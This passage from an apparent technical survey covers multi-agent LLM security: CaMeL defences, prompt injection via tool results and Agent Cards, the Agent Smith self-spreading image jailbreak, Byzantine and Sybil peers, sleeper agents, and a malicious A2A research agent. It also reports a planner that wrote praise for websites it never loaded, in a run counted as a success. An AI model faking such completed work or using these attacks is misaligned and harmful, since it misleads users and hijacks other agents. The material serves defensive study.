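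Most failures came from planning before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs another can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allows for it. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the parent's program continued without detecting the substitution. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the team had to add it to every tool description.

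Completion rates can also include tasks that were done poorly. In one task, the user asks for feedback on two people's websites, one of which contains a planted instruction. In a multi-CaMeL run that the study presents as a success, the planner wrote the feedback before either page had loaded, praising the design and content of sites it couldn't see. The attack failed and both people received a message, but the user had asked for feedback based on the websites.

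A system that refuses everything is safe from attack but useless, so security and usefulness need to be measured together. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a success only when a system both blocks a forbidden use of data and completes the matching permitted use. With multi-CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a 0.0% attack rate but completed only 7.2% of its tasks, so it would score poorly by that standard.

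### What a record of sources can miss

Multi-CaMeL still has several gaps, but it is a strong form of defence by provenance because software outside the models keeps the record of sources and acts on it.

In branch steering, untrusted data selects a harmful path that the plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates this on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where an attacker can use a fake button to lead the agent down a dangerous but valid branch. The attack doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the planner wrote that branch. False information that passes through the data channel, such as a wrong figure in a summary, doesn't violate it either.

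CaMeL can enforce security policies that would help with some of these cases, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without any, so that their results wouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of policies. Their measurements therefore leave out any drawbacks the policies would add, which may be large. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking section.

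Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how CaMeL tracks information. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step and CaMeL leaves the variable marked as public, even though the unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter and has the same flaw, so its rule against putting tool output into instructions might fail in similar cases.

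They built an alternative, a small programming language for agents with a computer-checked security proof. An agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that strict tracking need not reduce task completion as much as it does in CaMeL, though the test covered only single agents in one kind of task.

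Records of sources also have to stay reliable when agents are dishonest. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, compared unsigned labels with cryptographically signed ones. Unsigned labels worked among components that trusted one another but failed once they passed through a compromised agent, which could alter them. Signed labels remained reliable in a design where the software that connects agents to tools kept the signing key and its own record of each value's history.

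Zhang and colleagues found that preserving information and its lineage was not enough for systems to attribute permissions correctly. They also note that several contributions, each acceptable alone, can together enable a forbidden use. For example, a salary list without names and a staff list in the same order might each be harmless, but together they reveal what everyone earns.

Finally, multi-CaMeL works only in a tree, where every agent has one parent whose instructions it can trust. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that its principle, that data should not become more trusted by passing between agents, applies to any topology. But in a peer network no agent is in charge, and messages can travel in circles or through shared memory, so it is unclear whose text should count as the instruction. They leave this problem open.

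### Four broader and weaker defences

Builders who can't accept CaMeL's restrictions can combine less strict measures. In September 2026, a single author published a test of four such measures on one system of six agents. The attacks were more varied than those in MultiAgentDojo and included direct injection by a user, planted text in tool results, hostile messages between agents, and manipulation of the orchestrator. Without the defences, 31.2% of injections succeeded, and attackers could make four of the six agents exceed their roles despite instructions not to. With all four defences, the injection success rate fell to 4.2%.

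| Defence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages that record where content came from | Injection between agents fell by 91% |
| Cleaning inputs and outputs at agent boundaries | Injection through tool results fell by 78% |
| Giving each agent only the tools its role needs | No agent gained privileges beyond its role |
| Watching for unusual patterns of messages between agents | Caught 84% of attacks that spread through the orchestrator |

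In the job applicant example, the message did come from the orchestrator, which is all a signature would prove, so only the record of where the content came from would help. Limiting tools by role wouldn't have stopped OMNI-LEAK, because the database agent needs to read private records and the notification agent needs to send email. The harm came from combining these two permissions, each of which was appropriate.

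Cleaning text at boundaries depends on recognising a hostile instruction, and GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrase made that harder. Monitoring might detect a database agent asking for an email when the user had asked only about a department. Detection would be harder in the job applicants example, where the orchestrator sends the same calls as usual and the only unusual action is one extra email at the end.

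The 4.2% and multi-CaMeL's 0.0% come from different attacks on different systems, so they don't show which defence is better. Multi-CaMeL protects a hierarchy against planted text but not against a hostile user. The four measures cover more kinds of attack, but mostly make them less likely instead of ruling them out. The reported improvement also comes from one author's test of one system, and attackers who knew about the defences might do better than those in the test.

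## An attack that spreads from peer to peer

The attacks on pipelines and hierarchies had to get through a particular agent, such as a summarising reader or an orchestrator. In a peer network, an agent that receives a harmful input can pass it to several others, each of which can do the same, so the number of affected agents can grow like an epidemic. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulates such an attack and gives equations for its spread. Epidemic models for fixed networks also predict which topologies are most exposed, but experiments with language models only partly match these predictions.

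### One image among chatting agents

The simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that reads images as well as text. Each agent had an invented personality, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of ten images. In every round, the software split the agents at random into askers and answerers and put them in pairs. Each pair then had a short conversation:

1. The asker describes the kind of image it wants to discuss, and a search program picks the closest match from its album.
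2. The asker writes a question about the image and sends both to the answerer.
3. The answerer replies.
4. Both agents save the question and the answer, but only the answerer saves the image. If its album is full, the oldest image drops out.

The researchers slightly altered one image, intending the change to go unnoticed by people. The search program then tended to pick that image whatever the asker had described, and an agent that looked at it tended to produce a harmful sentence the attacker had chosen. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its training is meant to prevent.

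In the fourth step, the answerer now has the image in its album and sends it to another agent the next time it is an asker. The self-copying instructions used against pipelines spread only if each agent repeats them, but here the software copies the image exactly, so no agent has to cooperate.

### From one agent to nearly all of them

In a network of 256 agents with short, similar conversations, one altered image caused about 91% of the agents to produce the harmful sentence by round 16 and about 99% by round 24. More varied conversations delayed the spread to 90% of agents by up to three rounds. An attacker who had to jailbreak the agents individually, one per round, would have reached only an eighth of them by round 32. Ordinary instructions planted in text or written on an image infected no agents.

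The largest simulation had a million agents, and the attack reached almost all of them in 27 to 31 rounds. This run started with the image in 1,024 albums to reduce computation, whereas the paper's abstract describes an attack that starts from one agent. By the paper's formula, starting from one agent would have added about 14 rounds, even if every transmission had succeeded and no agent had ever lost the image.

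These results are dated, and the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers designed the image using the same models that the agents ran. A population in which half the agents ran a second model, InstructBLIP, was also vulnerable, but to an image designed for both models. The agents only chatted, and nothing inspected the images they exchanged.

Some attacks with smaller alterations failed even though the image still spread quickly from album to album, because fewer of the agents that carried it produced the exact harmful sentence. Some agents wrote something similar, which the strict scoring did not count. An agent can therefore pass on an attack without showing any sign of it, and a monitor that checks only for harmful output would miss that agent.

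### When the infection dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with a simple model. In it, *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, β is the chance that an asker with the image passes it to an answerer without it, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image during a round.

In a random pair, the chance that the asker carries the image and the answerer does not is *c*(1 − *c*). There is one pair for every two agents, so new carriers make up β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 of the population each round. Over the same round, a share γ*c* of the population loses the image. For a large population, this gives

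d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

At the start *c* is tiny, so 1 − *c* is close to 1 and the share of carriers changes at a rate of about (β/2 − γ)*c*. The share grows if β is more than 2γ. If β is 2γ or less, the infection dies out however many agents carry it at first. The 2 appears because a carrier can pass the image on only when it is the asker, which happens in half of the rounds.

An infection's spread slows as it grows because carriers meet other carriers more often. It levels off when new infections equal recoveries, so β(1 − *c*)/2 = γ, which gives *c* = 1 − 2γ/β.

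For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the share of agents carrying the image settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. At that level, 7.5% of the population gains the image in each round and 7.5% loses it. Raising γ to 0.4 would be enough to end the infection. The paper counts an agent as infected only if it also behaves harmfully, so the infected share *p* equals α*c*, where α is the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully. If α is 95%, the infected share settles at about 71%.

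Large populations offer little protection. At the same rates, an infection that starts with one agent takes about 24 rounds to reach half of a population of 1,000 and only about twice as long, 47 rounds, to reach half of a population of one million.

A smaller album raises γ, because images drop out of it sooner. In one set of runs, cutting the album from ten images to two lowered the infected share in round 16 from 78% to 54%. The infected share still reached 90%, about five rounds later than with ten images. Gu and colleagues point out that any defence that lowers β to 2γ is certain to work in their model, but they leave open how to build one.

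### What a fixed network changes

In *Agent Smith*, each agent has one randomly chosen partner per round. In a fixed network, an agent can write to all of its neighbours at once, so the spread depends on how many neighbours each agent has. In the standard model of an epidemic on a network, an infected agent infects each clean neighbour at rate β, now defined per link, and recovers at rate γ.

The model represents the network as an adjacency matrix *A*, a square table with a 1 where two agents have a link and a 0 where they do not. Let *x* be the list of each agent's probability of infection. While infections are rare, *x* changes at a rate of about (β*A* − γ*I*)*x*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Infections therefore multiply if β/γ is greater than the threshold 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. This eigenvalue is roughly the number of onward links available to each new copy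 as the attack spreads.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form for a false claim that passes between language-model agents. The table gives the results of the standard formula for three topologies with two-way links.

| Topology | Largest eigenvalue, *n* agents | Threshold for β/γ, 10 agents | Threshold for β/γ, 100 agents |
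|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | *n* − 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Star | √(*n* − 1) | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Chain | 2 cos(π/(*n* + 1)) | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With ten agents, an infection that crosses each link at a fifth of the rate at which agents recover would spread through the mesh but die out in the star and the chain. Adding agents makes the mesh much more vulnerable but has little effect on the chain, because an agent in a chain never has more than two neighbours.

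The chain in the table has links in both directions. In a strictly one-way pipeline, no agent can reinfect an earlier one, so the largest eigenvalue is zero and an infection cannot sustain itself. A harmful instruction can still travel from the first agent to the last and cause damage along the way. The threshold concerns whether an infection persists, which matters most in long-running systems.

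The calculation also assumes that every added link carries as much traffic as the existing ones. Niu and colleagues show that if each sender instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, the threshold is the same for every topology. *Agent Smith* works much like this, since an agent with a million possible partners still talks to one at a time. But if software broadcasts each agent's message to all its peers, every link adds exposure, and the mesh is as dangerous as the table suggests.

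### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

The model works with average probabilities, which are a poor guide to a system of five or ten agents. In a small network, a growth factor above the threshold of 1 makes an outbreak more likely but far from certain. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the false claim. In one setting, their formula gave a growth factor of 0.64, but 4.6% of runs still had an outbreak. With a factor of 1.20, 19.6% did.

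Transmission rates are also unlikely to be constant. Agents reword a text as they pass it on, so its chance of spreading can change at every step. If all the agents run the same model, they may all resist an attack or all fall for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, was immune to the self-spreading texts described earlier, so a network of agents running it would have stopped them in any topology. Several peers repeating a claim may also persuade an agent more than the same number of unrelated exposures would.

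Recovery depends on how the software stores what agents receive. An image in a small album eventually drops out, but an instruction in a permanent file may stay indefinitely. If the recovery rate γ is zero, any chance of transmission is above the threshold, whatever the topology. A short task, however, may end before the infection has spread far.

Finally, in the standard model, an agent that recovers stops spreading the infection but does not help its neighbours. But a language-model agent can also tell its peers that a claim is false, using the same links that spread the claim.

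### One liar among six agents

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how false information spreads in five topologies, each with six agents running GPT-4o-mini. All the agents answered a question, then repeatedly read their neighbours' answers and reasoning and revised their own. One agent was an attacker that gave a wrong answer and argued for it. Three sets of questions covered simple facts, common sense and mathematics. The researchers ran each test three times and measured the accuracy of the five honest agents.

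They conclude that more connected topologies are more vulnerable, but their results only partly support this. The full mesh has the most links, yet it did best in mathematics and better than every topology except the chain on factual questions. The star did worst on facts and common sense.

The attacker's position helps to explain this. Judging by the centrality figures in the paper's appendix, the attacker appears to have been at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the centre of the star, and the "star" appears to have also had links joining its outer agents in a ring. The first two columns of numbers in the table follow from those positions. The others give the change, in percentage points, in the honest agents' accuracy between their first answers and the tenth round.

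| Topology | Honest agents that read the attacker directly | Attacker's share of the messages they read | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1/2 | −9.3 | +0.5 | −2.8 |
| Ring | 2 | 1/2 | −15.7 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| Tree | 2 | 1/2 or 1/3 | −18.8 | −5.7 | −4.6 |
| Star with outer ring | 5 | 1/3 | −28.2 | −10.6 | −2.0 |
| Full mesh | 5 | 1/5 | −13.7 | −5.4 | −1.2 |

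In both the star and the mesh, the attacker could write to all five honest agents. But each honest agent in the mesh also read four honest answers, while each one in the star read only two. This would explain why the mesh held up better despite its larger eigenvalue. The chain did well on facts because the attacker had only one neighbour, and it might lose that advantage if the attacker were in the middle.

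The kind of question mattered at least as much as the topology. Mathematics accuracy fell by less than five points in every topology, probably because an agent can check a calculation more easily than a fact that a peer disputes. Two other attacks barely spread. When the attacker argued for prejudiced statements, the honest agents still identified them as biased at least 99.6% of the time in every topology. When five jailbroken agents produced harmful content in a mesh, the one honest agent did not join in. In terms of the epidemic model, the models' safety training had brought the transmission rate close to zero, so the network made little difference.

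The honest agents also influenced the attacker. In the bias test, the attacker's accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the mesh. In the tree, where it heard from fewer honest agents, its accuracy never exceeded 10.9%. The mesh's extra links therefore partly hindered the attacker.

This depends on honest agents being in the majority. With no attackers, the mesh answered 89.4% of the mathematics questions correctly. With five attackers, it answered 44.3% correctly, and the chain was more resistant than the mesh at most of the sizes tested. *NetSafe* also found that adding honest agents to a network with one attacker helped only a little, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

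### Links that carry corrections

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the spread of errors and corrections separately. They connected six GPT-3.5 agents in networks ranging from a chain to one linking every pair of agents, and tested them on questions from MMLU, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. Messages travelled in one direction only, so even the densest network was not a two-way mesh.

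To study errors, they took 500 questions that the system had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. To study corrections, they took 500 questions that it had answered incorrectly and gave one agent the right answer. In both cases they counted how often the system's final answer changed.

Denser networks spread both errors and correct answers more. One agent's error had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the fully linked network, while a correct answer had 10.5% more effect in the fully linked network than in the chain. The index used to measure these effects gives less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in how often errors changed the final answer must have been larger than 19%.

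Accuracy was highest in networks of medium density, which passed on useful answers without spreading every mistake. The gain seems small. In a later comparison with GPT-4o, a random network scored 84.3% on MMLU, a chain 83.0% and a complete network 82.4%.

Another test in the same paper showed that chains are vulnerable too. When Shen and colleagues put hostile instructions in one agent's prompt, the performance of simple topologies such as the chain and the tree fell by as much as 11.8%. A network that their own software designed, with dense links around reliable agents and fewer around the others, lost only 1.2%. The simple topologies probably lost more because their agents had no second source to compare with, which also made pipelines fragile under accidental faults.

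*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), a classification of risks from interactions between language models, notes that sparsely connected systems limit the spread of errors but make it harder for a group to correct them. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), highly connected agents pass on both reliable and unreliable information. A star network with a careful agent at its centre could therefore spread corrections quickly, though *NetSafe* tested only the opposite case.

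### Enough links for accuracy, few enough for safety

Niu and colleagues ran a small experiment with six copies of grok-4.3, varying the number of links between them. They planted a false claim in one agent and connected the agents in a ring (two neighbours each), a denser network (four) or a full mesh (five). Each agent had its own information source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, while reports from peers had a stated reliability of 80%.

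| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that accepted the claim directly, average of 36 tasks | Share of the other agents that ever accepted it, average of 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

More links exposed more agents, but a third of the exposed neighbours accepted the claim in every topology. This constant share follows from the experiment's design. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the source with the higher stated reliability, so only agents whose own source was below 80% accepted the claim. Four neighbours were enough for the claim to reach all of those agents, so a fifth did not change the final spread. The experiment confirms that extra links increase exposure when agents follow a fixed rule, but it provides little evidence about how easily grok-4.3 would believe a false claim in ordinary work.

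The paper's theoretical part combines the upper limit on links with a lower limit, which comes from voting. Suppose each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, their errors are independent, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours'. An agent then needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

The epidemic threshold sets the upper limit. If every agent has *k* neighbours, the largest eigenvalue of the network is *k*. Suppose an agent with a false claim exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average before correcting itself, and an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability *q*. The claim fails to take hold if 0.12 × *q* × *k* is less than 1.

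| Chance of adopting the claim (*q*) | Neighbours allowed by the epidemic limit | Neighbours that also give 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Any number up to 31 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | Up to 12 | None |

In the last row, no number of links works, because a network sparse enough to stop the false claim from spreading is too sparse for an accurate vote. Agents that check claims before passing them on would lower *q*, and lowering it from two thirds to one third would make 16 to 24 neighbours workable without removing any links.

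The numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of independent errors makes the lower limit too optimistic. If agents share mistakes, each would need more than 16 neighbours to reach the same accuracy, and might never reach it, but the upper limit would not change. The model also assumes that each agent makes corrections alone, so it leaves out the help that honest peers gave one another in the *NetSafe* mesh.

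## Dishonest and impersonated peers

When no agent is in charge, peers can reach a joint answer by sharing their own answers and voting. Suppose seven agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Five are honest, and three of them answer yes and two answer no. The other two are Byzantine. If both vote no, they turn a 3–2 majority for yes into a 4–3 majority for no.

The dishonest agents can also tell some peers yes and others no. An honest agent that hears two yeses from them counts five votes to two for yes, while one that hears two noes counts four to three for no. The honest agents then act on different answers, although each counted correctly.

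### Why one liar defeats three agents

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors. When one general sends a value to the others, all honest receivers must use the same value, and if the sender is honest, that must be the value it sent.

With unsigned messages, tolerating *f* Byzantine agents requires at least 3*f* + 1 agents, so three agents can't tolerate even one. Suppose A tells B "yes", and C tells B that A said "no". Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B can't tell which. Since A may be honest, B has to accept "yes". By the same reasoning, C has to accept whatever A tells C. A dishonest A can therefore make them disagree by telling one "yes" and the other "no". Even approximate agreement, for instance on a price, requires as many agents.

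A fourth agent solves the problem if the agents relay what they hear:

1. The sender gives its answer to the other three.
2. Each of them tells the other two what it heard.
3. Each takes the majority of the three reports it now has.

If one receiver lies, the two honest receivers each have two correct reports out of three. If the sender lies, all three receivers are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same result. Once each agent has taken a turn as sender, every honest agent can count the same list of votes.

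Tolerating more Byzantine agents requires more relaying. With seven agents, two of them Byzantine, the original method takes 156 messages to share one agent's answer and 1,092 to share all seven. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong found methods whose message counts grow much more slowly. They also proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer than *f* + 1 rounds when up to *f* agents may be Byzantine.

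### Seven agents in five topologies

The relaying method assumes that every agent can write directly to every other. In a sparser network, messages pass through agents that may alter them. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement then also requires at least 2*f* + 1 paths between any two agents, with no intermediate agent on more than one path. Byzantine agents can corrupt at most *f* of the copies sent along these paths, which leaves at least *f* + 1 correct ones.

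The table applies both limits to seven agents with two-way links and shows how many Byzantine agents each topology can tolerate, wherever they are in the network.

| Topology | Links | Fewest separate paths between two agents | Tolerated without signatures | Tolerated with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Star | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Star with outer ring | 12 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
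| Full mesh | 21 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The mesh can tolerate two Byzantine agents because it has the required seven agents (3 × 2 + 1) and six separate paths between each pair, more than the five it needs. In the star, every message between outer agents passes through the centre. Dolev (1981) observes in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* that in any tree, including stars and chains, almost every faulty member can prevent agreement. The ring has two paths between each pair, but if they deliver contradictory copies of a message, the receiver can't tell which is correct. Joining the star's outer agents in a ring gives each pair three separate paths, which is enough to tolerate one Byzantine agent.

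### What signatures change

A digital signature lets a receiver check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. Signatures therefore prevent an agent from misreporting what an honest peer said. If a sender signs different answers for different receivers, they can catch it by comparing the answers.

Lamport and colleagues show that signatures allow agreement with any number of Byzantine agents, as long as the honest ones can reach one another through honest agents. The ring can tolerate one Byzantine agent because the other six still form a chain. The star and the chain can't, because a Byzantine agent at the centre of the star or in the middle of the chain can refuse to pass messages on.

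Honest agents can agree on the list of votes and still get the wrong result. In a mesh of seven agents, five of them Byzantine, signatures ensure that the two honest agents see the same votes, but they still lose 5–2. Signatures raise the number of Byzantine agents that a majority vote in this mesh can tolerate in practice only from two to three, and even then the four honest agents must all give the same answer.

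### Honest agents that make mistakes or change their minds

Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting relies on all working processors producing the same output from the same input. They also argue that a few traitors can change a vote only when the honest generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. Neither point applies well to language-model agents, because honest agents can give different answers to the same question, and an answer to a factual question can be wrong however close the vote is.

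Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among seven honest agents is right about 97% of the time. If two of the seven are Byzantine and always vote for the wrong answer, the vote is right about 74% of the time, which is worse than asking one honest agent. Two Byzantine agents are within the classical limit for this mesh, but staying within it guarantees only that the honest agents agree on how everyone voted.

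But copies of one model are unlikely to err independently. If the honest agents always err together, the vote is right 80% of the time with or without the two Byzantine agents, so the extra copies don't improve accuracy.

The classical theory also treats the number of traitors as fixed. A loyal general doesn't become a traitor by reading a traitor's message, but a language-model agent may adopt a peer's wrong answer and argue for it, as honest agents did in *NetSafe*. A network that starts with two wrong agents can have four by the time it votes. Agents could avoid this by voting before they read one another's answers, but then they couldn't correct one another's mistakes.

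### Peers that grade one another

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt the classical methods to language-model agents. They count an honest agent that gives wrong answers as Byzantine, because its peers can't distinguish it from a liar. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1. Each round then has four steps:

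1. The agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It rates each neighbour's answer, under a prompt that tells it to solve the problem independently first.
3. It discards the lowest-rated answers, up to a set number *F*, but only those it rated below its own.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their ratings, then keeps or revises its own.

An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on the confidence that each agent reports in its own answer, so a dishonest agent can claim to be certain. SAC does not use this reported confidence, but its extra judgement requires more model calls. Seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls per question, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

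The network also needs enough links for answers to get through after agents discard some of the answers they receive. Lee and colleagues use a property called *r*-robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside its own group. SAC requires the network to be (*F* + 1)-robust, which ensures that at least one agent's information can still reach all the others.

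A ring fails this test even for *F* = 1. If it is split into two arcs, each with at least two agents, every agent has at most one neighbour in the other arc and might discard that neighbour's answer. A star and a chain fail because some agents have only one neighbour. A seven-agent mesh is 4-robust, so SAC can use *F* = 3.

This is one more than the classical limit of two. SAC can exceed that limit because it doesn't require honest agents to reach the same answer. It guarantees only that information keeps flowing and that no reliable agent keeps an answer it rates below those of all its reliable peers. Because this guarantee depends on the agents' ratings, it is only as good as their judgement. The method is also meant for questions whose answers an agent can check for itself.

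In most of the experiments, four of the seven agents ran a stronger model, two ran a weaker one and one was dishonest. In the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, three were dishonest and none ran a weaker model. The table gives results for the full mesh. "Honest majority" means the share of questions on which a vote among the honest agents gave the correct answer.

| Test and stronger model | Stronger agents before discussion | Honest majority, CP-WBFT | Honest majority, SAC |
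|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini | 81% | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| 30 common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics), Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics), Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics), GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

SAC prevented most of the damage that dishonest confidence did to CP-WBFT, and it did about as well in the sparser networks tested. It usually added little to what a stronger agent could do alone. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every HMMT-25 problem before any discussion, and discussion with three dishonest peers made them slightly worse. A user who doesn't know which agents are honest would still benefit, because the first answer of a randomly chosen agent in that group was right only 57% of the time.

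The dishonest agents made the test fairly easy. They sent a stored answer that a weaker model had given to a different kind of question, and claimed full confidence in it. An agent that works through the problem itself has little trouble rejecting such an answer. The dishonest agents didn't argue for a plausible mistake, tell different peers different things or plant instructions to rate them highly.

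In another test, on 30 mathematics problems, the honest majority was right 83% to 97% of the time, with no steady decline as the number of dishonest agents rose from one to three. Lee and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory about the network, but it may also be because the attack was weak.

Shared errors remain a problem because the agents that produce and rate the answers run the same model. If all four stronger agents make the same mistake, each will probably rate it highly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar failure, in which an overconfident agent gives correct answers low ratings and stays wrong.

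### Scores based on past answers

Another approach is to judge agents by their record. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) gives each agent an initial credibility score, such as 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the joint answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1. The system estimates each agent's contribution, *c*, and multiplies the agent's score by 1 + η*cr*, where η sets how fast scores change. Agents with higher scores have more influence on the next answer.

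For example, if η is 0.2 and an agent is responsible for half of a completely wrong answer, its score falls by 10%. After ten such answers, the score is about 0.17 and the agent has much less influence.

Because the scores depend on past results rather than on how many agents agree, the method can work even when most agents are dishonest. The team tested it on groups of five small models, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, credibility scores raised the accuracy of randomly linked Qwen2.5 agents from 65% to 75.5%. The paper's text claims consistent gains, but its table includes one loss, of seven points, for Mistral agents answering research questions in a chain.

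However, the system is no longer a network of equals, because a coordinating model combines the answers and a judge model grades them. Ebrahimi and colleagues assume that the coordinator is trustworthy, but an attacker who corrupted either model could control the results. An attacker could also answer honestly until its score was high before giving false answers. If the system lets agents join freely, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name with a score of 0.5.

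### One attacker with many names

Counting votes requires knowing that each vote comes from a different agent. Lamport and colleagues assume that a receiver always knows who sent a message, and Dolev assumes that every processor knows the members of the network. Alchieri, Bessani and colleagues treat groups whose members and size are unknown as a separate problem in *Knowledge Connectivity Requirements for Solving Byzantine Consensus with Unknown Participants*.

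In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur describes an attacker who joins a peer network under many identities, each of which looks like a separate participant. He argues that under realistic conditions, a network can't rule this out without a trusted authority to vouch for identities.

Without signatures, the classical limit is that *h* honest agents can tolerate at most (*h* − 1)/2 Byzantine ones. Five honest agents can therefore tolerate two, but an attacker who registers a third false identity exceeds the limit, and one who registers six outvotes the honest agents. Against 100 honest agents, 50 false identities are enough. Signatures don't prevent this attack, because the attacker can create a valid key for each identity.

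Language-model agents can easily create false identities, because one program can answer under many names. A network can make this harder by charging for membership or requiring each member to prove who owns it. Proof of ownership would also show when several agents belong to one company, so the network could give them a single shared vote.

### How agents of different owners find one another

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents built by different organisations give each other tasks. Google published it in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

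An agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a file its owner usually publishes at a fixed address on the owner's website. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, where to send requests and how to authenticate. Another agent, the client, finds the card there or through a registry and reads it to decide whether the agent suits the task. If it does, the client sends it a request. The client doesn't see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plans, and can judge it only by its card and replies.

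The owner can sign the card. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a signature can help a client check that nobody has changed the card and that it comes from a recognised signer. This protects against an impostor who copies a trusted agent's card and substitutes another address, provided the client checks the signature and knows whose it should be. Signing is optional, however, and a dishonest owner can sign a false card, so a signature doesn't show that the description is true or that the agent will behave honestly.

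### False descriptions

An agent's owner writes its list of skills, and a client may choose the agent based on that list. Ghumare compares the examples in the list to "product copy". In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues tested how much the wording matters. They added a second flight-booking agent to a list of agents and asked two older models, GPT-4o and a Gemini model, to choose an agent for each of 106 tasks.

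The models chose the agent with a positive description over one with a negative description about 98% of the time. When the two descriptions had a similar tone, the models still chose the more positive one about 84% of the time. An agent whose description was repeated three times won about 90% of the tasks. An attacker may therefore be able to attract work with flattering text that contains no instructions for a filter to detect.

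An attacker can also put instructions in the card, as Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates. This is another form of indirect prompt injection. The client reads cards to decide where to send a task, so the instructions can influence the client before the malicious agent has received any work.

In *Linguistic Firewall*, Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026) tested a system that chose agents by reading their descriptions. Instructions planted in those descriptions misdirected the system in at least 67.3% of cases. The researchers' alternative never reads the descriptions. It gives every agent a set of test questions, records whether the agent answers correctly without using tools it shouldn't, and uses a simple formula to predict from these results which agent will do best on a new question. On the MMLU benchmark, the attack success rate fell to between 0.2% and 2.4%, because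 the planted text no longer reached the part of the system that chooses agents.

Test results are better evidence of an agent's ability than its owner's claims are, but they reveal less about its intent. The researchers also tested "sleeper" agents, which misbehave only when a request contains a particular trigger. The system could learn to avoid these agents because the test questions included the triggers, which a real attacker would keep secret. The owner of a remote agent can also change it after it has passed the tests.

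### A research assistant that bought shares

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed what a malicious remote agent can do once a client has chosen it. A user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passed the request to a remote research assistant through A2A. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent further messages of its own in the same conversation.

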